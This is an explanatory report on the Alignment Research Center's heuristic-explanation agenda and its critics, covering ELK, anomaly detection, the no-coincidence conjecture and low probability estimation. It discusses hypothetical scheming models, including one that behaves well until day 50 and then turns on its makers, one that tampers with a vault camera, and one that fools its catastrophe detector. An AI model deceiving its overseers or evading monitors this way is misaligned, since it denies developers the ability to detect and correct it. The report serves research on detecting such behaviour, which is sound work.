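# Skepticism about formal heuristic explanation as an alignment strategy

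## What is a heuristic explanation, and how would it help align AI?

Heuristic explanation is an approach to AI safety that tries to account for the behavior of neural networks with formal arguments that fall short of proof. Its main proponent is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Developers today judge a network mostly by its outputs. They cannot say why its billions of learned numbers, the weights, produce those outputs, so good behavior in testing offers limited assurance about situations that the tests did not cover. ARC hopes for an algorithm that would work out from the weights how often a network would do something disastrous, even if no tester had ever seen it happen. Developers could then train the network until that figure was acceptably small. (A separate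 team at ARC used to run evaluations of AI models; it left, became METR, and has no part in this work.)

### A diamond, a vault and a camera

The agenda began with a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system is a predictor, a network that takes a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose forecast footage looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might end with a replica on the pedestal, or with a tampered camera that still shows a diamond after the real one has gone, and the footage would look perfect. But the predictor could hardly have forecast that footage correctly unless its internal calculations reflected the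 tampering. ARC calls the problem of getting such information out, when people cannot check the answer themselves, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

Developers could attach a second component, a reporter, to the network and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" But they can supply reliable answers only for scenes that people understand, and on those scenes an honest reporter and a "human simulator" would earn the same score. The honest reporter translates the predictor's internal representation into human terms. The human simulator computes what a person would conclude from the footage, so it would still answer "yes" when fake footage shows the diamond in place. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of cleverer training strategies and gave a reason why each could fail. They counted a strategy as failing if it broke down for any plausible way the predictor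 might work internally, even an unlikely one.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a post from late 2022, proposed another route. Developers would collect footage without any tampering and find out why the network predicts a steady diamond there. If the network simulates physics, the reason might be that the camera picks up light from atoms whose arrangement stays the same from frame to frame. Suppose a thief then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture is as steady as before, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, so the usual reason no longer holds. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) means flagging outputs like this one, which look normal but came about for a different reason than usual. Developers would not need to know in advance what the tampering looked like.

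This strategy needs a definition of "reason" that a computer can work with. Proof is the best understood candidate, but ARC does not expect proofs to be available. Nobody is likely to prove, from the weights of a large physical simulator, that a diamond present now will probably still be there a second later. ARC therefore looked for something weaker than proof.

### Arguments short of proof

Mathematicians already use something weaker than proof when they guess at results they cannot prove. The main example in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) is the twin primes, pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but it is easy to estimate how many lie below a given number. By the prime number theorem, a number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were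 independent events, both would hold for x near n with probability about 1/(ln n)². Adding up that probability over every number to one million gives about 6,250 pairs.

The two events are not quite independent. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Division by 3 lowers the estimate. Neither x nor x + 2 is divisible by 3 one time in three, where independence would predict four times in nine, so the estimate needs a factor of 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and the factors for larger primes get closer and closer to one. Together with the doubling, these factors multiply the first guess by about 1.32, which raises it to 8,248. The Prime Pages' *Twin Primes*, a reference page on record primes, lists that figure beside the actual count, 8,169. The estimate, which has no proof, is off by about one percent.

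The same reasoning can go badly wrong. Applied to pairs (x, x + 1), the presumption of independence predicts, with probability one, infinitely many prime pairs. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is (2, 3). The probability of one accounted for the chance of an unlucky run of numbers, but not for the chance of having missed a connection between x and x + 1. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that nobody can rule out a missed connection for the twin primes either without a proof.

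A heuristic argument is a quantitative argument that rests on reasonable but unproved assumptions and that a better argument can overturn. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They cautioned against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal definition, they could not check how often equally good arguments support false conclusions.

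ARC wanted that formal definition. A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and either reaches a verdict or returns nothing. ARC's counterpart is a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best estimate of the quantity, even if the set is empty. It takes a set of arguments because no single one is conclusive. If one suggests a high value and another a low one, the estimator has to weigh them together.

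Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have. For instance, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and repeating an argument should not change its estimate. Such conditions are harder to meet than they look. For example, an estimator might accept only proofs of upper and lower bounds and use the midpoint as its estimate. If two quantities A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them, this estimator gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of one half. The probabilities add up to two, but they should add up to one because exactly one combination must occur. In 2022 the three researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties. They also did not expect even a good estimator to improve with every argument, because a valid argument can sometimes make an estimate worse.

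A heuristic explanation is a heuristic argument, written in a formal language, for why a computation behaves as it does. For example, the small primes explain the surplus of twin primes, and ARC wants explanations of this kind for neural networks. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the explanation may be as large as the network and just as unreadable to a person. That would not matter for the plan, because an algorithm would use the explanation, not a person. Most interpretability research looks inside networks for structure that people can understand, and accepts a partial understanding.

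### Estimates that do not trust the sample

The cheap way to learn how a network behaves on average is to run it on random inputs and take the mean. ARC wants to avoid this, and a small example shows the difference. It comes from ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post whose author speaks for himself and not for the whole organization. The Liouville function λ(i) equals +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Someone wants its average over the first 2³⁰ numbers, about a billion, and has time to work out λ for only m of them. There are two estimates:

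Sampling: (1/m) × the sum of the λ values checked

Mechanistic: (1/2³⁰) × the same sum

The two estimates differ only in the factor in front of the sum. Suppose m is 1,000 and the checked numbers split 510 to 490, so the sum is 20. Sampling gives 0.02, while the mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000002. Sampling assumes that the billion unchecked numbers resemble the thousand checked ones. The mechanistic estimate starts from a heuristic argument that λ should be +1 about half the time and that its value at one number doesn't help predict its value at another. The starting estimate is therefore zero, and each checked number adds only its own value to the total. Mathematicians have proved the first assumption, and the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved. The mechanistic estimate is better here because the true average is close to zero and the 0.02 from sampling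 is noise.

ARC calls an estimate of a network mechanistic if it follows from the weights and never assumes that unseen inputs resemble sampled ones. ARC acknowledges that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The method can still use randomness, so one may choose the thousand numbers at random as long as one does not generalize from them.

An estimator that doesn't generalize from samples can be badly wrong. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred checked inputs, out of 2ⁿ possible ones, and the only available argument suggests an average of zero. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. In ARC's view, a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, which is nearly zero. If the network outputs 1 everywhere, the estimator will stay wrong until it receives an explanation of that fact. ARC believes a short explanation must exist, based on what it calls the no-coincidence principle.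 Much of the skepticism about the agenda starts with this belief.

ARC accepts this handicap because the case that worries it most is deceptive alignment, also known as scheming, in which a model behaves well during training or testing in order to pursue other goals later. Even a thousand good answers from such a model are no evidence about the input on which it would misbehave.

Even so, a mechanistic estimator would be a poor tool if sampling were always more accurate for the same computing time. Since 2025, ARC has organized its work around the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that for any architecture, meaning the design of a network apart from its particular weights, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time, on average over random instances. This gives the estimator a definite target, because the mean of 1/ε² runs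 has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. For example, 10,000 runs bring the typical error down to a hundredth of the output's standard deviation.

An estimator should need only the weights of a random network, because the network has learned nothing, and ARC reports estimators that beat sampling on some random networks. For a trained network, the estimator also receives an explanation, which may be no longer than some fixed multiple of the weights. The explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC requires one explanation to work for a whole range of randomly chosen questions about the network. In the version of the conjecture that would matter in practice, an algorithm must also find the explanation during training, in roughly the time that training takes. This would roughly double the computation, which ARC regards as a small overhead.

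### The plan in 2026

ARC hopes to align a powerful model by estimating how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, such as attempting a coup or sabotaging a successor's training. A monitoring program would detect structure as it forms in the weights during training. The program would turn that structure into advice, extra information that lets an estimator designed for random networks work on the trained one. The estimator would use the advice and a description of the inputs the model will receive to compute the probability of a catastrophe, and developers would train the model to lower it.

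The monitoring has to happen during training because inspecting the finished network might be hopeless in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from the finished code beyond which outputs go with which inputs, and a network's weights might end up like that. ARC tries to avoid this problem by recording the network's structure as it forms.

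"Catastrophe" needs a computable definition too. *Competing with sampling* defines it with a detector, perhaps built from other AI models, that labels each output as catastrophic or not. One process searches for the kinds of input that trigger the detector most often, while another adjusts the model so that those inputs trigger it less often. A model smarter than the detector might fool it, which ARC treats as a separate problem. Catastrophes may also be so rare that no sample of practical size contains one.

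Low probability estimation (LPE) is the task of estimating the probability of very rare events, and it is the most direct use of a heuristic explanation. Suppose the detector fires only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the detector fires once in 10¹⁸ inputs, and measuring that rate by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results. ARC acknowledges that the example is simplistic. The structure in a real network would be far more intricate.

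The other intended use of heuristic explanations is MAD. Mark Xu of ARC gave an example in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. An AI system checks the date each day, behaves well if it is earlier than day 50, and otherwise turns on its makers. Training covers only the first forty days. Any explanation of the system's good behavior in training has to include that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the check gives a different result, and the detector raises an alarm before anybody knows what the system was about to do. Filan doubted that every treacherous plan would show up as an anomaly, or that harmless novelty would go unflagged. Xu agreed that this was the central issue.

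MAD is no longer central to the plan. The Mike's-Eye View lists it as optional and "mostly on the back burner", because nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Other parts of the plan are not much further along. The author writes that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial problem in turning learned structure into advice, and he calls the choice of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC has also spent little time on inputs from the real world, where some sampling is unavoidable, since nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people ask for homework help. ARC considers sampling safe there because training has shaped the model to look good but has not shaped the world. So far, only the estimators for random networks exist, and the rest of the plan is still being researched.

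### From 2021 to 2026

When ARC published the ELK report in December 2021, its researchers hoped to make significant progress, or at least to understand clearly why the problem was hard, by the end of 2022. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* followed in November 2022. By then ARC was dividing its effort among formalizing heuristic arguments, using them for mechanistic anomaly detection, and finding explanations. It next worked on low probability estimation, including an experiment on small language models. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes this experiment and the earlier papers. In 2025 ARC reorganized around the matching sampling principle, partly to make its work more concrete. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor recalls finding ELK sensible as philosophy but having trouble imagining experiments that would test it on current models. Paul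 Christiano, a co-author of both the 2021 and 2022 papers, returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and has since described its answers to critics as bolder and more falsifiable than a year earlier.

Many of those critics know the work from inside. Matolcsi wrote *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) as a former ARC researcher who had come to doubt that the plan was viable. He thinks that explaining everything relevant in a large network may be out of reach, and that ARC has no good way to distinguish behavior that needs explaining from facts a model simply learned from data. ARC recommended his posts to its own readers. One of its researchers replied that he found three objections most serious: false alarms in mechanistic anomaly detection, tiny probabilities lost in the noise in low probability estimation, and the learned facts. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had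 already named finding the explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk. An outside commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* objected that ARC rests its whole agenda on one undefended idea of what an explanation is, and would prefer mathematics built around realistic networks to mathematics that assumes nothing about them. Time is another concern, as the Mike's-Eye View predicts that it will be years before ARC can test any technique for choosing what a model should be aligned to.

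## Does every surprising behavior have an explanation?

ARC's plan assumes that surprising behaviors have explanations. Without one, a mechanistic estimator would stay wrong about the behavior. Because ARC plans for the worst case, it needs an explanation for every behavior, however unusual. Its reasons for expecting one come from mathematics.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked in a recent paper why mathematicians are often confident in unproved statements. Part of his answer is the no-coincidence principle, which holds that anything that looks like an outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. Mathematicians routinely rely on this sort of confidence. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) describes someone who wants to prove B and notices that A implies B. Before trying to prove A, they need some sense of whether A is likely to be true.

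ARC's 2025 post *A computational no-coincidence principle*, by researcher Eric Neyman, illustrates the idea with the digits of π. Nobody has proved that each digit turns up equally often, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason why any digit should be more common. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, there ought to be a reason, though perhaps not a proof. A similar imbalance does occur among primes. In a certain sense, those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are more common than those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians understand heuristically why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

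ARC's version is stronger than Gowers's, which puts no limit on the explanation's length. As Matolcsi describes ARC's version, every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation that, in the right formal language, is not much longer than the statement itself. ARC needs this limit because it could not use an explanation vastly larger than the network. ARC sees a trained network as another mathematical object with a surprising property. The network predicts its training data far better than one with random weights would, so in ARC's view there must be a reason.

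### A version that could be false

ARC found that only some researchers shared this intuition and that such an informal claim was hard to argue about, so in 2023 it formulated a precise conjecture. A preface to the forum copy of *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes belief in the conjecture as "at least partly load-bearing" for the agenda, although ARC had not worked on the conjecture directly for a while.

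The conjecture concerns circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple logical operations (gates) on bits. A circuit is reversible if every gate can be undone, so that two different inputs never give the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that some polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, takes a circuit C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

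- Whenever P(C) is true, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

"Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The advice string is meant to point out whatever structure gives the circuit its property.

A random circuit should lack P. At n = 20, for example, about 1.1 trillion of the 60-bit inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so about a million should do so. The chance that none does is one in a number with roughly 455,000 digits. ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates, and the number of different circuits this can produce at n = 20 has fewer than 70,000 digits, so luck alone should not give P to any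 of them.

Yet some circuits have this property. The circuit that flips every bit obviously has it, because it turns the zeros at the end of an input into ones. ARC conjectures that every other circuit with the property also has it for a reason that can be written down briefly.

ARC first tried simpler properties, such as a circuit outputting 1 on every input. But many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so this would not be a coincidence. A verifier could also check this property without any advice, by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Reversible circuits avoid both problems, as far as ARC knows.

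### Why 99% is enough

If the second condition covered every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists, and ARC, believe to be false. A single input that breaks P(C) is enough to show that it fails. NP = coNP would mean that whenever P(C) holds, there is also a short, checkable certificate that it does.

At 99%, the verifier's task is easier because it only has to detect some structure that random circuits lack and that could lead to P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ strings of those 2n bits end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of still ending in n zeros after scrambling, so the circuit has P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier must accept all circuits of this kind because some of them have P, even though most don't. These errors are allowed because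 hardly any random circuits leave a third of their bits unchanged.

This makes the conjecture more believable but less useful to ARC. A verifier's acceptance shows only that P might hold, which is much weaker than an accurate probability. Neyman also acknowledged that the advice might work without describing the circuit's structure in any natural sense. Polynomial-length advice could be far too long for a network with a trillion weights, although ARC suspects that nearly linear length would be enough.

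### Attempts to settle it

Neither a proof nor a disproof is likely soon. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably cannot prove it, since nobody can rule out that some huge circuit has the property by chance. A disproof would imply that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P ≠ NP. A counterexample would also be hard to exhibit, because a short proof that the circuits in some family have the property could itself serve as the advice. When a commenter made this point, Neyman replied that it rules out only constructive disproofs, since one could still show that every verifier misses some circuit without producing the circuit.

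The remaining evidence is indirect. ARC proved a no-coincidence principle for graphs with far more triangles than expected, and Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended it to other polygons, but ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to be interesting. ARC also experimented with small random reversible circuits that have property P, and Neyman reported that the structure responsible was immediately visible. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because structure is easier to spot in a small circuit. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

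*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) argues that, given an extra assumption about how evenly one problem translates into another, a verifier that works at 99% can be turned into one that works at any level below 100%. The computation needed to run it may grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The post's author leaned towards thinking the conjecture false. Jacob Hilton, another ARC researcher, replied that the amplified version still seemed plausible to him and that he saw no particular reason to believe the extra assumption.

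Circuits are only a stand-in for neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, tried to address networks directly. To call a network's behavior a coincidence, one needs to know when random networks behave like random functions. Dunbar and Aaronson found that this depends on the activation function, the simple function that each neuron applies to its input. In a very wide random network, outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs.

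If k is the correlation between a network's responses to two inputs at one layer, the correlation at the next layer is a power series in k. The constant term of this series is the activation function's squared mean divided by its mean square. The function tanh has mean zero, so the constant term vanishes and the correlation shrinks exponentially with depth. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant term of 1/π. Two unrelated inputs therefore have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer, and further layers push it towards 1. Subtracting a constant from ReLU to make its mean zero prevents this.

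Dunbar and Aaronson then stated a no-coincidence conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The property meant to be rare is that no input of n values, each +1 or −1, makes every output negative. They said they were agnostic about whether the conjecture is true. The conjecture as printed seems to need a correction. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each makes every output negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so on average one of them does. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have the property, and no verifier could accept all of those while rejecting 99% of random networks. Requiring only half of the outputs to be negative would make the property rare again.

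The result is also limited because it relies on an approximation from physics, and because the remaining dependence between outputs shrinks more slowly than it does for reversible circuits unless the network is exponentially wide. It does not yet cover trained networks, though it gives a baseline to compare them with.

### Three awkward cases

Matolcsi finds the principle "dubious" but at least somewhat plausible. He and his colleagues at ARC went through many famous theorems and conjectures and nearly always found a heuristic explanation that seemed about as simple as the statement. He names three cases that trouble him.

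The hardest case is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places, and the conjecture says that one exists for every size that is a multiple of four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC could find no simple argument for it. The obvious estimate even suggests that there should be none of size 100. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ grids of that size, and two random rows agree in exactly half of their places about 8% of the time. If the 4,950 pairs of rows were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices would be about 10⁻²⁴³⁰. Yet mathematicians have constructed Hadamard matrices of size 100. The constructions explain why particular sizes work, but nobody has an explanation that covers every multiple of four.

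The other two are theorems, so the only doubt is how long their explanations must be. The Basel problem is to find the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which is π²/6. Jacobi's four-square theorem states that the number of ways to write a positive whole number as a sum of four squares is 8 times the sum of its divisors that are not multiples of 4. For 2, this gives 8 × (1 + 2) = 24. Both facts take a line to state, and Matolcsi is not convinced that their simplest explanations are as short. He adds that this is hard to judge without a formal language for explanations or a definition of simplicity.

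He says ARC is now "sort of committed" to believing that the Hadamard conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. He calls this an awkward belief to base an alignment agenda on. An explanation may still be found, so the example does not refute the principle. But ARC could give the same answer to any unexplained fact, so a list of examples can do little to test the principle until ARC defines explanation.

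### One notion of explanation for everything?

Even someone who accepts the principle might doubt that ARC knows what the explanations will look like. Vaintrob, who had spent about three months on a work trial at ARC, raised this objection in the comments on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. A diagram in the post shows heuristic explanations supporting everything else, and he thought ARC had justified that placement with little more than loose associations. He compared it to Stephen Wolfram's belief that cellular automata, simple grid-based programs, will yield a theory of all physics. Cellular automata may be interesting and even useful to physicists, but that is no reason to treat them as the foundation of physics.

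Vaintrob thought it was productive to study which parts of a system one can treat as independent. But he doubted that a language built from independence assumptions would be the natural one for neural networks, whose behavior probably depends on special features of the world and of learning. He asked, for example, which independence assumption suits the part of an image network that handles the texture of a cat's fur, and said ARC had no guess. He preferred to start with realistic systems, as physicists did when they noticed that very different materials behave alike near certain transitions and built a general theory from that observation.

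Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations, and said his reply did not fully rebut it. Of the claims ARC might make, he was comfortable defending the search for a mathematical account of networks rather than a story told in human concepts. He thought basing that account on independence was a reasonable best guess, but that ARC should not be too attached to it. He considered the detailed list of properties that an estimator should have probably too specific, and said ARC had spent too much effort on it. He preferred mathematics to stories because interpretability research had rarely beaten simple baselines on practical tasks, and because a capable AI will have concepts that people have no words for.

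Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, challenged Vaintrob's alternative. As an example of progress in interpretability, Vaintrob had cited strong evidence that networks store more meaningful features than they have neurons. Greenblatt replied that people would have predicted most of this without looking inside a model, and that human-written explanations account for approximately none of what a network's training achieves. Vaintrob agreed that they account for a negligible amount overall, but maintained that the features researchers find are easier to interpret than those older methods would give. The exchange weakens the case for the main rival to ARC's approach, but it is no evidence that ARC's own notion of explanation is right.

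In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, Vaintrob later withdrew part of his criticism. He had thought it a mistake to look for one language that combines logic with statistics, but he changed his mind after a conversation with Scott Aaronson about the no-coincidence principle. A circuit might always output zero for a logical reason, because it searches for a counterexample to a true theorem. Another might almost never output a string of 100 zeros for a statistical reason, because part of it behaves like a random scrambler. A full explanation of circuits' surprising properties would need both kinds of reason.

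He still rejects the principle in its most ambitious form. Some true statements have no proof, so some circuits would behave as they do for reasons that nobody can establish. Cryptography also allows a circuit to have a surprising property that nobody can detect without a secret key. These objections weaken Neyman's conjecture less than they weaken a general theory of explanation. The verifier may accept any circuit that visibly searches for counterexamples, whether or not one exists, and the advice string can contain the key. Cryptography then makes the explanation hard to find, which is a separate problem.

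### From billiard balls to trained networks

Christiano made a broader case when he returned to ARC in 2026. Someone who works through the dynamics to predict how simulated billiard balls will move, or how a search algorithm will do on random logic puzzles, may be badly wrong at first. An algorithm predicted to succeed 1% of the time might succeed 99% of the time. Christiano argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the system well enough for the analysis to agree approximately with the experiment. When physicists can't explain a result, they assign graduate students to work on it until it makes sense.

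Machine learning is the exception because anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated math problems, but nobody can predict that rate by analyzing its weights. Christiano hypothesizes that neural networks differ from other computational systems only in being more complex. He thinks explanations very likely exist, but he gives less than even odds that ARC can find them efficiently.

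The historical record he cites comes from phenomena that people chose to study. A commenter on Neyman's post argued that this selection explains the record, because mathematicians work on questions they find beautiful or interesting, while most true statements are arbitrary and have no shorter explanation than "we checked it and its true". If an arbitrary program has not stopped after 15,000 steps, for example, there may be nothing more to say. Training selects a network's weights for lowering the error, not for elegance.

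Hilton answered that the principle should depend on the complexity of the statement, not on taste. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 computations. If each has a 1% chance of doing something odd, about ten of them will, and these need no explanation. A coincidence needs one only when it is too unlikely to be expected by chance among all the cases it could have been picked from.

Under this rule, only some behaviors of a trained network must have a reason. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of choice. Suppose it correctly answers 90% of a formally defined set of 2¹⁰⁰ yes-or-no questions. Getting that result by luck would take more than 10²⁹ bits of choice, so if the principle is right, the network's success must have a reason. But one particular harmful reply to one particular prompt might take only some tens of thousands of bits to specify. Many possible networks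 would give that reply by accident, so the principle doesn't imply that there is a reason for it. *Refuting NCP*, a set of personal notes by a skeptic, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It suggests that the principle should hold for many loosely structured, compressible systems, but not in general.

ARC's current plan allows for some of this. The explanation only has to capture the structure the network has learned. Christiano accepts that there are endless unstructured details and leaves them to the estimator, which can use more computing time on them. A very specific question may also need its own extra advice. He expects misaligned behavior to come from a network's machinery for planning, memory and inference, which would count as learned structure. If so, the principle covers the behavior that worries ARC most. But if a harmful response is an accident of the weights,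 the estimator has to treat it as chance, and ARC's estimates for chance events are only meant to be accurate on average.

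## Could the explanation of a frontier model be too large or too hard to find?

Even if every learned behavior of a network has an explanation, ARC can use it only if it is small enough to store and cheap enough to find. ARC's *Competing with sampling* contains three separate claims, each harder to defend than the one before:

- For any setting of a network's weights, an explanation exists.
- The explanation is no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights.
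- If a training process can find the weights, another process can find the explanation in at most a fixed multiple of the training time.

The no-coincidence principle supports the first claim. Neyman gives a practical reason and a philosophical reason for the second, that the explanation is short. The practical reason is that ARC wants to train the explanation alongside the network, so updating the explanation should take no longer than updating the network. This makes a short explanation desirable but gives no reason to expect one. The philosophical reason does, because a network has room for only so much structure. ARC would regard a network with far more structure than its weights could encode as another outrageous coincidence.

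In the third claim, the explaining process receives the same random seed as the training process, so it has access to the initial weights and every choice of training data. The explanation doesn't have to be checkable afterwards. Suppose the training process draws many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. The explaining process can record that the winner was a lucky draw, but it has no short proof of this, so the estimator has to rely on the record without checking it. ARC considered a version with checkable explanations, but it would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights, or by a trillion for a network with a trillion weights.

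The "fixed multiple" requirement is also loose. A method could meet it and still cost a thousand times as much as training, which no developer would pay. ARC's hope of only doubling the cost depends on the further assumption that the multiple is small.

### ARC's argument from 2022

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC named the search for explanations as the main technical risk but argued that it might still be feasible. It first compared the size of an explanation with the size of the model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. If an explanation of a simple behavior, such as a tendency to use "happy" and "smile" together, also needs at most 175 billion parameters, a blind search through all possible explanations would take no longer than one through all possible models.

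Nobody trains models by blind search, so the argument has to work step by step. Suppose a training method tries small random changes to the weights and keeps the ones that improve the model. If ARC has a good explanation before such a change, it only needs to find the matching change to the explanation, which should be no larger than the change to the weights. ARC thought that if this worked, something similar would very plausibly work for gradient descent, the standard method, which calculates each small change instead of guessing it, but ARC did not work out that case in detail.

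ARC then gave a counterexample to its own premise. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. But the explanation of some regularity on the grid might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, which could take more bits to describe than the rules. There is no limit to how much longer than the rules such an explanation could be.

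ARC gets around this by considering gliders, small clusters of live cells that travel across the grid. Gliders produce a noticeable regularity only if there are many of them, which requires a grid big enough for them to arise often by chance. Someone who uses as much computation to search random clusters as the simulation uses on its random cells should therefore find gliders about as quickly as they appear. So ARC replaced its claim about the size of explanations with the claim that finding an explanation should take no more effort than finding the model and running it.

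This works for common patterns. An explanation of typical behavior can leave out rare patterns because they have little effect on it. But ARC wants to estimate the probability of rare catastrophes, and a search of this size might never find the pattern that causes one.

ARC also argued that if the search proved infeasible, alignment might have a deeper problem. Any method of choosing safe actions has to distinguish actions that protect people from actions that only make the cameras show safe people. If no efficient algorithm can do that, even perfect labels for every training example would not be enough to train a reporter. ARC wanted to understand the simpler task of telling such cases apart first, and one of its test cases came from number theory. Fermat's test checks whether n is prime by raising another number to the power n − 1 and dividing the result by n. If n is prime, the remainder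 is 1 unless the other number is a multiple of n. But when n is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, the remainder is also 1 for every number that shares no factor with 561. So primes and composite numbers can pass the test for different reasons. Mathematicians have better tests that reject composites like 561, but ARC wanted to know whether an algorithm could derive one mechanically from Fermat's test. In 2022 it had neither a strong argument that such distinctions are always feasible nor a compelling counterexample.

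A critic might say that ARC had only moved the hard part of alignment into a step called "finding explanations". ARC replied that finding an explanation is a well-posed search problem once somebody has defined what counts as one and how to score it, whereas much of alignment lacks even a definition of what to search for.

### Apples, the Moon and gravity

Matolcsi worries about what the score would reward. In the plan he described in 2025, the search would have a computing budget set as a percentage of the training cost. It would build the explanation piece by piece, starting with whatever was easiest to explain and counted most towards the score. Before the budget ran out, the explanation should cover every part of the model's behavior that could conceal deception. Capacity allocation is the problem of getting the search to use its budget on the right things.

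He gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. It uses both facts but has no theory that connects them. By most ordinary standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A score based on those standards would push the search towards rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned. That could take arbitrarily more computation than training did, and the search might run out of computation before it reached anything relevant to deception.

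Matolcsi doubts that anyone can separate the model's own reasoning from facts about the world cleanly enough to explain only the reasoning. He also thinks that ARC will sometimes need the model's reasons for a belief about the world, such as its estimate of how likely it is to see a signal to begin a coup after release. The model's own behavior may also have causes that the model cannot identify, as human behavior does, so the search could waste effort there as well. He concludes that the score would have to depend on what the model knows, but he worries that this idea treats the model too much like a person. When he left, ARC was studying a small network that finds the second-largest number in a list, and he thought it made no sense to ask what that network understands.

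ARC also considered working backwards from the catastrophe detector, by joining the model to the detector and tracing which parts of the model affect the detector's output. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no actual plan for how to do the tracing.

In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, a defender of the agenda pointed out that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Nobody specifies whether gradient descent should memorize separately that apples fall and that pears fall or learn a rule that covers both. It arrives at a sensible division by lowering the error. If the score for explanations were similar enough to the training objective, the search might divide its effort in the same way. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because he thinks training succeeds by favoring simple models that fit the data, and this preference doesn't rule out scheming. An explanation search would have to explain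 any scheming reliably, even though that would make nothing simpler and would be irrelevant to the model's performance, while ignoring everything else that is irrelevant to performance.

### One explanation and a variable budget

Christiano answered Matolcsi in 2026, after returning to ARC. He said that ARC had a much more concrete plan by then and that explaining a network's computations no longer seemed to require capacity allocation. The change is in the estimator:

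2025: G(X | π)

2026: Gₘ(X | π)

Here X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and m is the amount of computation available. In 2025 there was one estimator, and everything it needed had to be in π. Now there is a family of estimators, one for each value of m.

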